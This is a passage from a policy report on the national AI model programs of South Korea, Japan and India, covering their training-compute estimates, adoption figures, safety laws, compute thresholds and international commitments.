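where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To predict a token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

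SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 33 billion active parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens. The model's estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

A.X K1 also provides a rare chance to check the formula. SK Telecom planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days, at an expected 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, which gives a total of about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The formula's estimate is a fifth lower, which is good agreement for a rule of thumb. However, the total is based on a plan, not a measurement, and the company later expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips.

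| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| K-EXAONE | 23 billion | 10–20 trillion (assumed) | 1.4–2.8 × 10^24 |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 10–20 trillion (assumed) | 0.6–1.2 × 10^24 |

The assumed token counts for LG's and Sarvam's models are close to the range that other builders have disclosed. The top of that range is the 20 trillion tokens Upstage used to train the first Solar Open, according to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Even if the true counts are three times as high as assumed, every model in the table stays below 10^25 FLOP.

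Among the Korean models, more compute did not lead to higher scores. By this estimate, SK Telecom used about 60 percent more compute on A.X K2 than Motif used on Motif 3, but A.X K2 scored 12 points lower. The difference in scores must come from the data, the design and the later training.

Kan and colleagues put Motif's total computing cost, including experiments, at only about $15 million, and conclude that any major state could afford a good open model. The compute estimate is consistent with that low cost. SK Telecom planned about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for A.X K2, which implies roughly 5.2 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At that speed, Motif's 768 chips could have completed the pre-training of Motif 3 in a month. India's mission has 50 times as many processors as Motif, though many are slower and other users share them.

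Training a capable model takes experienced engineers as well as money for chips. Motif spun out of a company that builds AI infrastructure software, and its engineers had already trained smaller models from scratch. A ministry with $15 million but without such a team would probably get a much worse result.

### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omissions are technical. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) gives a fuller formula for training that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them. This repeats the first two of the six operations per parameter, raising the total by a third to eight. Reading long texts also takes extra work because the model compares each token with the others around it. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) counts these comparisons separately, along with the component that sends tokens to different sub-networks.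 Under the 2021 formula, the comparisons add about 10 percent for a model of A.X K1's dimensions reading 4,096 tokens at a time, as A.X K1 did for most of its training. At 32,768 tokens, they would add about 76 percent.

The formula also excludes compute used outside the main training run, such as for failed experiments and post-training. A.X K2's post-training was small, at about 0.3 trillion tokens compared with 8.2 trillion for pre-training. Motif's seven specialists probably added more compute relative to its main run.

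Applying the formula only to new tokens would leave out training inherited from an earlier model. LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging the first K-EXAONE, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Upstage started Solar Open 2 with some of its predecessor's weights. Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active parameters, so every 10 trillion tokens of new training would add 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the compute it inherited.

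Compute that other developers paid for is the hardest to count. SK Telecom used stronger open-weight models to generate some of A.X K2's training text, and Motif took most of the examples for its first stage of post-training from Nvidia's published datasets. Neither practice violates the Korean rule on training from scratch, which concerns weights, but both mean that a national model's ability comes partly from foreign computing power. If such models and data were no longer available, Korean developers would have to pay for more of this work themselves and might fall further behind.

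### The distance to 10^26

Schwab and colleagues take 10^26 operations as the frontier threshold. A.X K1 used about a fiftieth of that, and Motif 3 about a hundredth. None of the omissions above is nearly large enough to make up the difference.

Chips were the main constraint. A finalist using 1,000 B200 chips in the Korean competition would need about six years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed SK Telecom planned for. Sarvam was reportedly awarded 4,096 H100s for six months, which could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, assuming Sarvam received the full award and each chip ran as fast as SK Telecom expected for A.X K1.

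The newly planned clusters are much larger. South Korea's 10,000 Vera Rubin-class processors could perform 10^26 operations in a little over seven months if each ran only as fast as a B200 did in SK Telecom's plan, and the newer chips should be faster. On the same assumption, Noetra's 27,500 processors could do it in under three months. Large clusters lose some speed to coordination and breakdowns, and both governments may divide the chips among several models. But if the hardware arrives on schedule, South Korea could have a developer above the 10^26 threshold by 2028 and Japan could have one by 2029. American and Chinese runs would be much larger by then, so crossing the threshold would not by itself put either developer at the frontier.

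## Who uses the models, and what they use instead

So far, few developers have used the national models, apart from the companies that built them. Korean developers mostly build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the most popular chatbots in India are American. In South Korea this may begin to change on 15 December 2026, when the government plans to launch public services that run on domestic models.

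### Download counts

SK Telecom's A.X K1 had about 8,800 downloads in the four days after its technical report came out on 7 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT*. Upstage's Solar Open 2 had passed 13,000 downloads by 2 August, according to *Dopamo's 4th Round* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 87.5 million downloads of Qwen models in December 2025, or 8,800 every four or five minutes.

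| Models | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | about 8,800 | four days in January 2026 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | over 13,000 | release to 2 August 2026 |
| Four most-downloaded Korean models | 1.57 million | about 30 days to early September 2026 |
| All Meta models | 227 million | 2026, to about July |
| All Google models | 418 million | 2026, to about July |
| All Qwen models (Alibaba) | 2.06 billion | January to July 2026 |

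Comparing one Korean model with all of Qwen is unfair. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, many small enough for a laptop, while A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked.

Even so, Korean models as a group get few downloads. In September, *글로벌 오픈모델 다운로드, 한국 비중 0.4%뿐* (이, 2026) reported an analysis by the Korean company Vidraft of the 300 most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models had 58.8 percent of the downloads, American models 26.7 percent and Korean models 0.4 percent. Two of Vidraft's own models, which are existing open models adapted to run on ordinary processors, accounted for more than half of the Korean downloads. Only two other Korean models made the list. The model in 291st place had about 270,000 downloads in 30 days, so at most two models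 from the national competition can have reached that number.

### What a download measures

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so automated tests and bots inflate the totals, especially for small models. One small model that other programs use to compare the meaning of sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by news.baeke.info (2026). None of the 25 most-downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022.

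Download counts exclude use on a developer's own servers. For example, SK Telecom can run A.X K2 for millions of phone subscribers without anyone downloading it.

Download totals also vary by source. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 2.06 billion in seven months. Alibaba's figure probably includes downloads from other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

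Downloads are still useful for large comparisons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats them as the closest available proxy for adoption, and Lambert and Brand found that other measures of use show the same trends. Bots might inflate a total several times over, but they are unlikely to explain why Chinese models have about 150 times as many downloads as Korean ones.

### What Korean developers build on

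Derivatives, or models adapted from an existing one, are better evidence of use than downloads because someone has to work with the original model to make one.

In a study for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, examined 7,939 derivative models published by 1,993 Korean accounts on Hugging Face. Of the 1,845 published between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent were based on a Chinese model, 35.9 percent on an American one and 14.9 percent on a Korean one. The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023, 7.2 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, according to 이.

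Chinese models took share mostly from American ones. From 2023 to 2026, the American share fell by about 44 percentage points while the Chinese share rose by 48, so Korean models could have lost only four or five points. Korean models were never the usual choice, even among Korean developers.

Qwen was the base for 864 of the 2026 derivatives. LG's EXAONE family had 171 and Kakao's Kanana 49, as Moon (2026) reported in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*. That leaves only about 55 for all other Korean models, including those from SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver and Motif. The August contestants' models had been out for only a few weeks when the count ended, so a count for all of 2026 would be fairer to them. According to Moon, even Naver borrowed components from Qwen, and it lost its place in the national competition as a result.

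Counts of derivatives are also biased, because many derivatives are hobby projects or quick experiments, and a bank that adapts a model to its own records will not publish the result. Choi's figures therefore show which models developers choose for experiments, which are not necessarily the ones large companies run.

API traffic, the requests that programs send to a hosted model, is a closer measure of everyday use. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks them by how much text they process. Chinese models' share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months, Lambert and Brand found. No Korean model ranked near the top in 2025, according to ZDNet Korea, which blamed a lack of worldwide access, documentation for foreign developers and competitive prices. But those rankings predate the models from the national competition,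 and they don't count models that companies run on their own machines.

### Why companies say they don't use Chinese AI

Choi also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies, and none reported using a Chinese AI service. If the sample was representative and the answers were accurate, the true share is probably below 3 percent. He found no Chinese service among the ten most-used chatbot apps in Korea in July, and no mention of Chinese models in the public code of 36 major companies.

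The survey and the derivative counts can both be right. A company that buys a customer-service chatbot knows the seller's name but may not know which model the seller adapted. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association told ZDNet Korea that much development work was already based on Chinese models, and that companies' perceptions were very different. A manager might also be reluctant to admit using Chinese AI. The companies' main objections to it were possible data leaks (80.2 percent) and unclear handling of personal data (67.7 percent). Both concerns apply more to a chatbot hosted in China than to downloaded weights on a Korean server. Only 31.3 percent doubted its performance or quality.

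Cost is one reason developers choose Chinese models. An official at a Korean startup told Moon that it mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic. Choi reported that Chinese models' output was priced at about 1/34 of the price of output from comparable top models. According to Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, the difference shrank to about fourfold for a full benchmark run, probably because the Chinese models write more text to finish the same work.

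Korean developers also lose little Korean-language performance by using Qwen. In a test by the National Institute of Korean Language, Qwen models scored 2.18 and Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 2.22, ZDNet Korea reported.

Model size may be the hardest disadvantage to overcome. The models competing in August have roughly 250 to 750 billion parameters. Kim considers them too large for many small firms to run and wants smaller and industry-specific versions. The competition rewards teams for approaching the world's best models, so they had good reason to build large ones, but most developers want models they can run cheaply.

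### Bae's admission

In July, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that the Korean public used American AI services while industry used Chinese open-weight models. In late September he wrote that the country had to take seriously how many workplaces still relied on those models, and that building a good model was not enough.

The South Korean government uses Chinese models too. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, a People Power Party lawmaker pointed out that the shared AI platform for civil servants included a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Bae confirmed that the public sector used Chinese models and said the platform would switch to models from the national competition. The switch would give the Korean developers a customer, but the government would have chosen them partly because they are Korean.

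Bae has warned that Chinese companies may not stay as open as they are now. Some have already tightened their terms. In November, Baidu excluded South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom from the licence for one of its ERNIE models, and extended the restriction to derivatives and the model's output. Later that month it released another ERNIE model under Apache 2.0, with no such limits. So a Korean company that builds on a Chinese model cannot count on getting the next version on the same terms.

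### Korea's "AI for All"

Three groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are due to launch their "AI for All" services on 15 December. Bae says the services will be free and as good as those of the global companies (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026).

Each company is adding AI to something Koreans already use (김, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). SK Telecom's service works by phone call and text message, which should help older people who don't install apps. Kakao's is part of KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. KT's will also be available on television and through partners' property and shopping sites.

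All three groups use domestic models. SK Telecom's service relies mainly on A.X K2, and LG AI Research is responsible for the models in Kakao's group, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*. The government is lending each group 512 Nvidia B200 chips, a substantial commitment to getting people to use the models. The total of 1,536 is about half the number that the three remaining teams in the national competition have for training.

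The new services have a large potential audience. KakaoTalk has about 48 million users, and KT's partners report a combined total of more than 60 million, which exceeds South Korea's population and must count many people several times. But these people can already use KakaoTalk and ChatGPT. The number who return to the new services after a month will be better evidence of success than the number who try them in the first week.

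The groups plan to begin with general chatbots and add agents in 2027 that can book train tickets or apply for public benefits. SK Telecom is working on a way to issue 83 kinds of official certificate. *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) reports concerns about privacy and about how the services will stay free after state support ends. Safety also matters more for agents than for chatbots. In SK Telecom's own tests, A.X K2 often accepted errors in reference documents, and an agent that does so could file the wrong application.

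### Sarvam's users in India

Sarvam's business relies more on services than on downloads. In July the company said its platform handled more than two million conversations and 10 million API calls a day (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). Its technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. SBI Life, an insurer in the State Bank of India group, is introducing Sarvam's conversational agents for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors.

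These figures come from Sarvam or describe planned reach, so they are weaker evidence than an independent count of users. They also cover several products. Sarvam's platform hosts other developers' open-weight models, and much of its work is transcribing speech and digitising documents. Ten million API calls a day therefore don't mean ten million uses of its 105-billion-parameter model.

Sarvam's revenue rose from Rs 1.5 crore to Rs 45.1 crore (about $5 million) in the last financial year. Indians spent two and a half times that year's revenue on ChatGPT between April and June 2026 alone. By May, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India, Google's Gemini had 229 million and Anthropic's Claude had 72 million.

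Sarvam may not need to win those users. A pensioner phoning about an identity record doesn't choose the model that answers, and an insurer may value support for Indian languages and local hosting more than general ability. Sarvam could become important to Indian public services while most Indians keep using American chatbots for everything else.

### What use means for limits on AI

A national model with few downloads could still be dangerous if it became the best open model for some harmful purpose, such as breaking into computer networks, because an attacker needs only one copy.

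How widely a developer's models are used is also a poor guide to what it could build next. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that few people had adopted models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot by the start of 2026, although both now make some of the strongest open models. Motif, which the Korean ministry eliminated in August, is developing Motif 4 for release in early 2027 as an alternative to Chinese models. Governments deciding whom to include in an agreement on powerful AI should therefore look at developers' staff, chips and results before their popularity.

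A model's popularity affects which limits a government will accept. If millions of Koreans get certificates and book appointments through A.X K2, the government will be reluctant to accept a limit on new training that stops SK Telecom from improving it. The existing service would keep running, but users might leave for better foreign ones. Replacing the model with a foreign one would also be expensive, because the companies would have to connect the new model to government systems and test everything again.

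Poor adoption of Korean models might not make the government more willing to accept limits either, and it may respond by supporting more builders. Bae treats industry's reliance on Chinese models as a reason to continue the national program. He also wants to give more startups and small firms access to chips now that GPUs are less scarce, according to 吳 (2026), in *南韓裴景勳副總理：Dokpamo計畫持續推動 並挑戰國家級前沿AI*.

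## Laws and international commitments that apply to the builders

South Korea, Japan and India do not currently require the makers of their national models to test them for dangerous abilities before release. South Korea comes closest, with a legal safety duty for very large models, but the threshold is about fifty times the training compute of SK Telecom's A.X K1. Japan and India rely mainly on guidance, and the international commitments are voluntary.

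### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed comparison of these rules. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 such provisions in 101 documents.

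The team also marked an area as a "confirmed absence" if a researcher had searched every type of official source for that jurisdiction and found nothing, and an outside expert had reviewed the findings without naming anything further. If the search was incomplete, the team marked the area as uncertain, so readers can tell a missing rule from an incomplete search. A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a law on the books, because a better-resourced search might find a rule.

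Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, according to the paper's abstract, though its conclusion gives the number as fifteen. Only 22 percent of the provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. The provisions on testing are especially weak. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and 90 accept self-assessment, which lets the organisation that built or uses a system check it itself.

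Most of the rules apply to organisations that use AI, such as banks, online platforms and government departments. Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on such rules because these countries have little influence over American developers. That is reasonable for a country that imports its AI, but it leaves a gap in a country whose companies publish model weights. Financial supervision and procurement rules don't cover a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a rented server. To reduce this kind of misuse, a government has to regulate the developer before it releases the model.

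Of the 127 prohibitions the study identified, one covers helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. Among the twenty jurisdictions in the study, only the EU has a binding duty in force for model developers to report serious incidents.

The abstract also says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body of the paper counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The abstract is probably right. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (2025), the heading of Article 30 refers to "support" for verification and certification, while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 refer to obligations. Article 32, which contains the safety duty, requires a developer to assess and manage risks, which it could do on paper without measuring what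 its model can do.

The three countries with the largest programs differ more in legal force than in the number of provisions:

| Country | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions | Provisions on reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 | 5 |

These counts have several limits. The researchers normally recorded one provision per section of a document, so a long, vague guideline can score higher than a short, strict law. They based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They left out military and national-security rules, many of which are secret. They needed AI-assisted translation to read Korean. The study does not check whether anyone complies with the documents, and it stops at 30 July 2026.

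### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The law regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

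The rules on generative AI already affect services built on the national models. A company must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and may have to label what the AI produces. An on-screen notice can be enough for a chatbot, but the ministry expects clearer labels on realistic images, video or audio that users can download and share. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, describes these rules. The three "AI for All" services due on 15 December will presumably have to follow them.

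High-impact AI is AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including health care, hiring, loans, student assessment and decisions by public bodies. Operators need plans for managing risks and protecting users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A ministry that used A.X K2 to decide who qualifies for a benefit would probably be operating high-impact AI. SK Telecom's duties would be less clear if it had only published the weights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain each duty covers, leaving that to the decree and guidelines.

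The Act's rules for high-performance AI apply to models that meet all three conditions in the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details. A model's cumulative training compute must reach 10^26 operations, it must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must have the potential for a broad impact on fundamental rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, protect users and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

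The state-of-the-art condition could exempt even the most powerful model in South Korea. A Korean company could train a model with more than 10^26 operations in 2028 and still be well behind the American leaders, so it might escape the duty if the ministry compared its model with the world's best. The condition makes more sense as a way to exempt old models that newer ones have surpassed.

None of the three conditions concerns whether the developer publishes the weights, so an open-weight model that met them would seem to be covered. But the duties fit a hosted service better, because a company that has published the weights can do little about risks it discovers later. If the ministry wants the duties to work for open models, it will have to make most of the requirements apply before release.

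The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, within limits set by the decree. A frontier model with ordinary customers shouldn't qualify, even if officials call it a national-security asset, but a separate version built only for the armed forces might.

Only one source, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, disputes that the safety rules exist in this form. It says the final decree only set dates and repealed an older regulation, but it is probably mistaken or describing a different text. Schwab and colleagues coded the decree's provisions from the original, and the International Trade Administration notes that the ministry has also issued guidelines on advanced AI safety.

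South Korea's rules for reporting AI incidents are unfinished. The Act creates no reporting channel, and the only Korean provision Schwab and colleagues found is voluntary guidance for financial companies. A draft notice would require operators of high-performance AI to report serious incidents within seven days, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry was still consulting on such a notice in the summer.

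### A year or more without fines

For at least the first year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. Officials say they may extend this grace period depending on international standards and market conditions. The grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest, the same month the third round of the national model competition closes.

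Some companies wanted the duties themselves suspended. According to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), the ministry rejected these calls in December 2025 but promised to enforce the duties flexibly. Companies therefore have to comply from the start, though they face little risk if they don't.

Some critics consider the law too weak, while others find parts of it too burdensome. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece about the draft decree, accuses the government of neutralising its own law. It quotes official documents that describe the grace period's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, approves of the law's support for industry but considers the compute threshold blunt and the reporting rules burdensome.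 It would prefer regulators to assess how systems perform.

The grace period makes little difference to the national models under the high-performance duty, because none of them is big enough for the duty to apply. It matters more under the labelling and high-impact rules, which cover services that millions of people may soon use.

### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no compute threshold, requires no tests and imposes no penalties. Companies that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while universities and research institutes only have to try. The government writes guidelines in line with international norms. It also studies cases in which AI misuse has harmed people's rights, and can then give developers guidance and advice. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) has the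 full text.

One basic principle of Japan's AI Promotion Act is to keep the ability to develop AI in the country, for competitiveness and national security. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says Japan aims to be the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the approach "innovation-first".

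Japanese companies cannot simply ignore the government. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The government can also set terms as a buyer. Its 2026 guideline on procuring generative AI has suppliers fill in check sheets on conformity and testing, and a system must pass a check before release and again after a major update to the model. Japanese developers whose models the Digital Agency is trying out therefore have a strong reason to comply.

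This kind of pressure works best on companies that need the government. Noetra depends on the state for its budget, and NEDO takes over its patents and copyrights under their contract, so officials have little need for a statute to influence it. A developer with private money and foreign customers has less to lose. Buying rules can make a model safer for a ministry's own staff, but they don't stop the developer from publishing a different version for everyone else.

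### India: voluntary guidelines

India has no AI statute. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) combine voluntary measures with technical safeguards and existing law. DW quoted Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, as saying that unlike the EU's detailed rules, India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures". Existing laws on information technology and personal data are meant to deal with problems such as deepfakes and unauthorised use of data.

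The guidelines address loss of control over AI, which many stricter laws do not cover. They call for human approval before an autonomous AI system takes a critical action. They also propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies can report without risking a penalty, which may make them more willing to admit failures. But companies face no penalty for failing to report, so they could submit mostly minor problems and leave out the embarrassing ones.

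India's Press Information Bureau lists three new bodies: a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. The guidelines assign technical validation and safety research to the institute. Schwab and colleagues found that neither it nor any other safety or evaluation institute they examined has enforcement powers.

The only binding Indian provision in the study comes from the country's rules for online intermediaries, which were amended in February 2026. A platform that fails to act on certain illegal material can lose its legal protection for what users post. A company doesn't fall under this provision just by building a model, so Sarvam can publish weights without triggering it.

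### Compute thresholds and the national models

Three laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra safety duties.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Adversarial testing, incident reports; fines for breaches |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and potential for broad impact | Risk assessment and reduction, user protection, reports to the ministry |
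| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The main duties apply only above a revenue threshold | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports |

By the estimates given earlier, none of the national models reaches even the lowest compute threshold, so none falls under a compute-based safety duty in South Korea, California or the EU. A.X K1, for example, used about a fifth of the compute at which the EU's threshold is set.

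K-EXAONE 2.0 may come closest to the compute thresholds, because South Korea counts cumulative compute and LG built the model by enlarging an earlier one. If LG trained it on another 10 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters, that would add 2.2 × 10^24 operations to the first model's estimated 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^24. The total would be between a third and a half of the EU threshold and at most about a twentieth of the Korean one.

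At the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K2, the 1,000 GPUs promised to each Korean finalist for 2027 could perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in a little over seven months. A finalist that used them for a single run of that length could have EU safety duties if it offered the model in Europe, but no high-performance duties in South Korea, where the threshold is ten times higher.

The frontier program's 10,000 processors could pass the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in about three weeks. Sarvam's reported chip allocation would also have been enough to pass it, but India has no such threshold.

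Compute is a practical test because a regulator can estimate it before training begins, from the planned number of chips and days. But it is a poor guide to danger, and getting worse. Motif 3 outscored Korean models trained with more compute. If developers keep finding ways to train with less, a model could become very good at attacking networks without coming near 10^26 operations. This supports ITIF's preference for performance-based rules better than its complaints about paperwork do. A regulator could use compute to choose which models to examine and capability tests to decide what their developers must do. It would also need the power to examine a smaller model when early tests looked worrying. Schwab and colleagues say both the EU and South Korea have the power to designate models, though it is easier to see how the EU would use it, because the AI Office can act on what it finds.

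### When the regulator is also the sponsor

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs the national model competition. It also administers the AI Basic Act, writes the detailed rules and decides how strictly to enforce them. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law-journal article, describes the ministry's rule-making as a recalibration of the Act.

The ministry also promotes the models. On 11 August, a week before it announced which teams would advance, it publicised Epoch AI's listing of all four teams' models as notable, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). Shin & Kim explained in May that, under an amendment to the Act that was due to take effect in July, the ministry planned a scheme to confirm which AI products public buyers should consider first.

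These roles can conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. An official who has promised the president a top-ten model by the end of the year will be reluctant to delay its release for a safety investigation. A damaging test result would also reflect badly on the people who chose the builder. The frontier program will make the conflict worse, because the state is to own part of the company and share its profits.

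The conflict extended to the testers. South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of ETRI, a state research institute, as the title page of the safety institute's guide to the EU's code of practice shows. ETRI was also competing to build a model, as a member of NC AI's team. That overlap ended when the ministry dropped NC AI in January, but the safety institute still depends on a government that wants the remaining teams to succeed.

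Even so, there is evidence that the institute can be independent. In ROK-FORTRESS, its joint test with Scale AI, it placed LG's K-EXAONE in a group with notably higher risk, and it published that result although LG was the best-placed contestant in the ministry's competition.

A bigger weakness is that the institute tests models too late. By August 2026 it had tested 42, all after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that South Korea has no legal channel for receiving models before release. By contrast, five American companies give the US government's testing centre access before launch. The UK's institute tested an OpenAI model before release on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take experts about 20 hours.

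The ministry replied that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. By its count, the UK had done so only twice, jointly with the United States, and Japan, Canada and several others never had. It added that only South Korea's institute had published results for Kakao's Kanana. This is a fair defence of the institute's openness, but it doesn't address the timing or the ministry's several roles. The ministry did not say whether it would introduce testing before release.

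Copying the American approach might not help much. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials proposed up to 30 days of access to the most advanced closed models, and participants discussed leaving out open-weight models. Most of the Korean national models are open-weight. Early testing is most valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

The ministry needs an answer soon because its security project is funding a model to find software weaknesses, a skill that a safety tester would want to measure. Two groups competed to build the model, one led by SK Telecom with Upstage and the other by Naver Cloud with LG, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). The ministry could make early access for the institute a condition of the funding without a new law.

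India has a similar arrangement. MeitY supplies Sarvam's chips, expects to hold shares in the company, and wrote the guidelines asking it to regulate itself. Japan divides the work a little more, with METI paying for Noetra and the prime minister heading the body that coordinates AI policy. But every minister sits on that body, and its main task under the Act is to promote AI. Moving the Korean institute to a separate agency with its own budget would reduce the conflict, but it would help less if the agency still had no right to see models before release or delay their release.

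### International commitments

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues found that it adds no duties specific to general-purpose models, because it covers AI systems in general. The eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the treaty have therefore not promised under it to restrain their model builders.

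Companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen, including Naver, Samsung Electronics, Cohere and France's Mistral AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep below that level. They also agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Naver published its own in June 2024, and Cohere followed in early 2025.

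These promises are not legally binding, and most of the builders covered here did not make them. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Sarvam were not among the sixteen signatories. Of the five companies that led teams in the first round of the Korean competition, only Naver's group had signed, and the ministry eliminated its team. The South Korean government, which co-hosted the summit, could have made the same commitments a condition of its chip loans. California has since made part of the idea law by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

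The state safety institutes, including those of South Korea and Japan, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Common methods would let one institute build on another's results, and Korean test results could be used to warn Japanese users about a model they can download. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given its body the power to act on its findings.

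The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced another voluntary declaration. Companies there also pledged to share aggregated information on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Tamil would help Indian users, but the pledges do not limit what a developer may build or publish.

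## Whether more builders make agreement harder

More builders make a limit on powerful AI harder to agree on and keep. How much harder depends on how many builders could develop the capability being limited and how much control their governments have over them. The problem is still hypothetical, because the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have not agreed on any such limit.

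### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chow quotes former American officials who supported the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November. At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI and Beijing was courting other countries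 with open-source models, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

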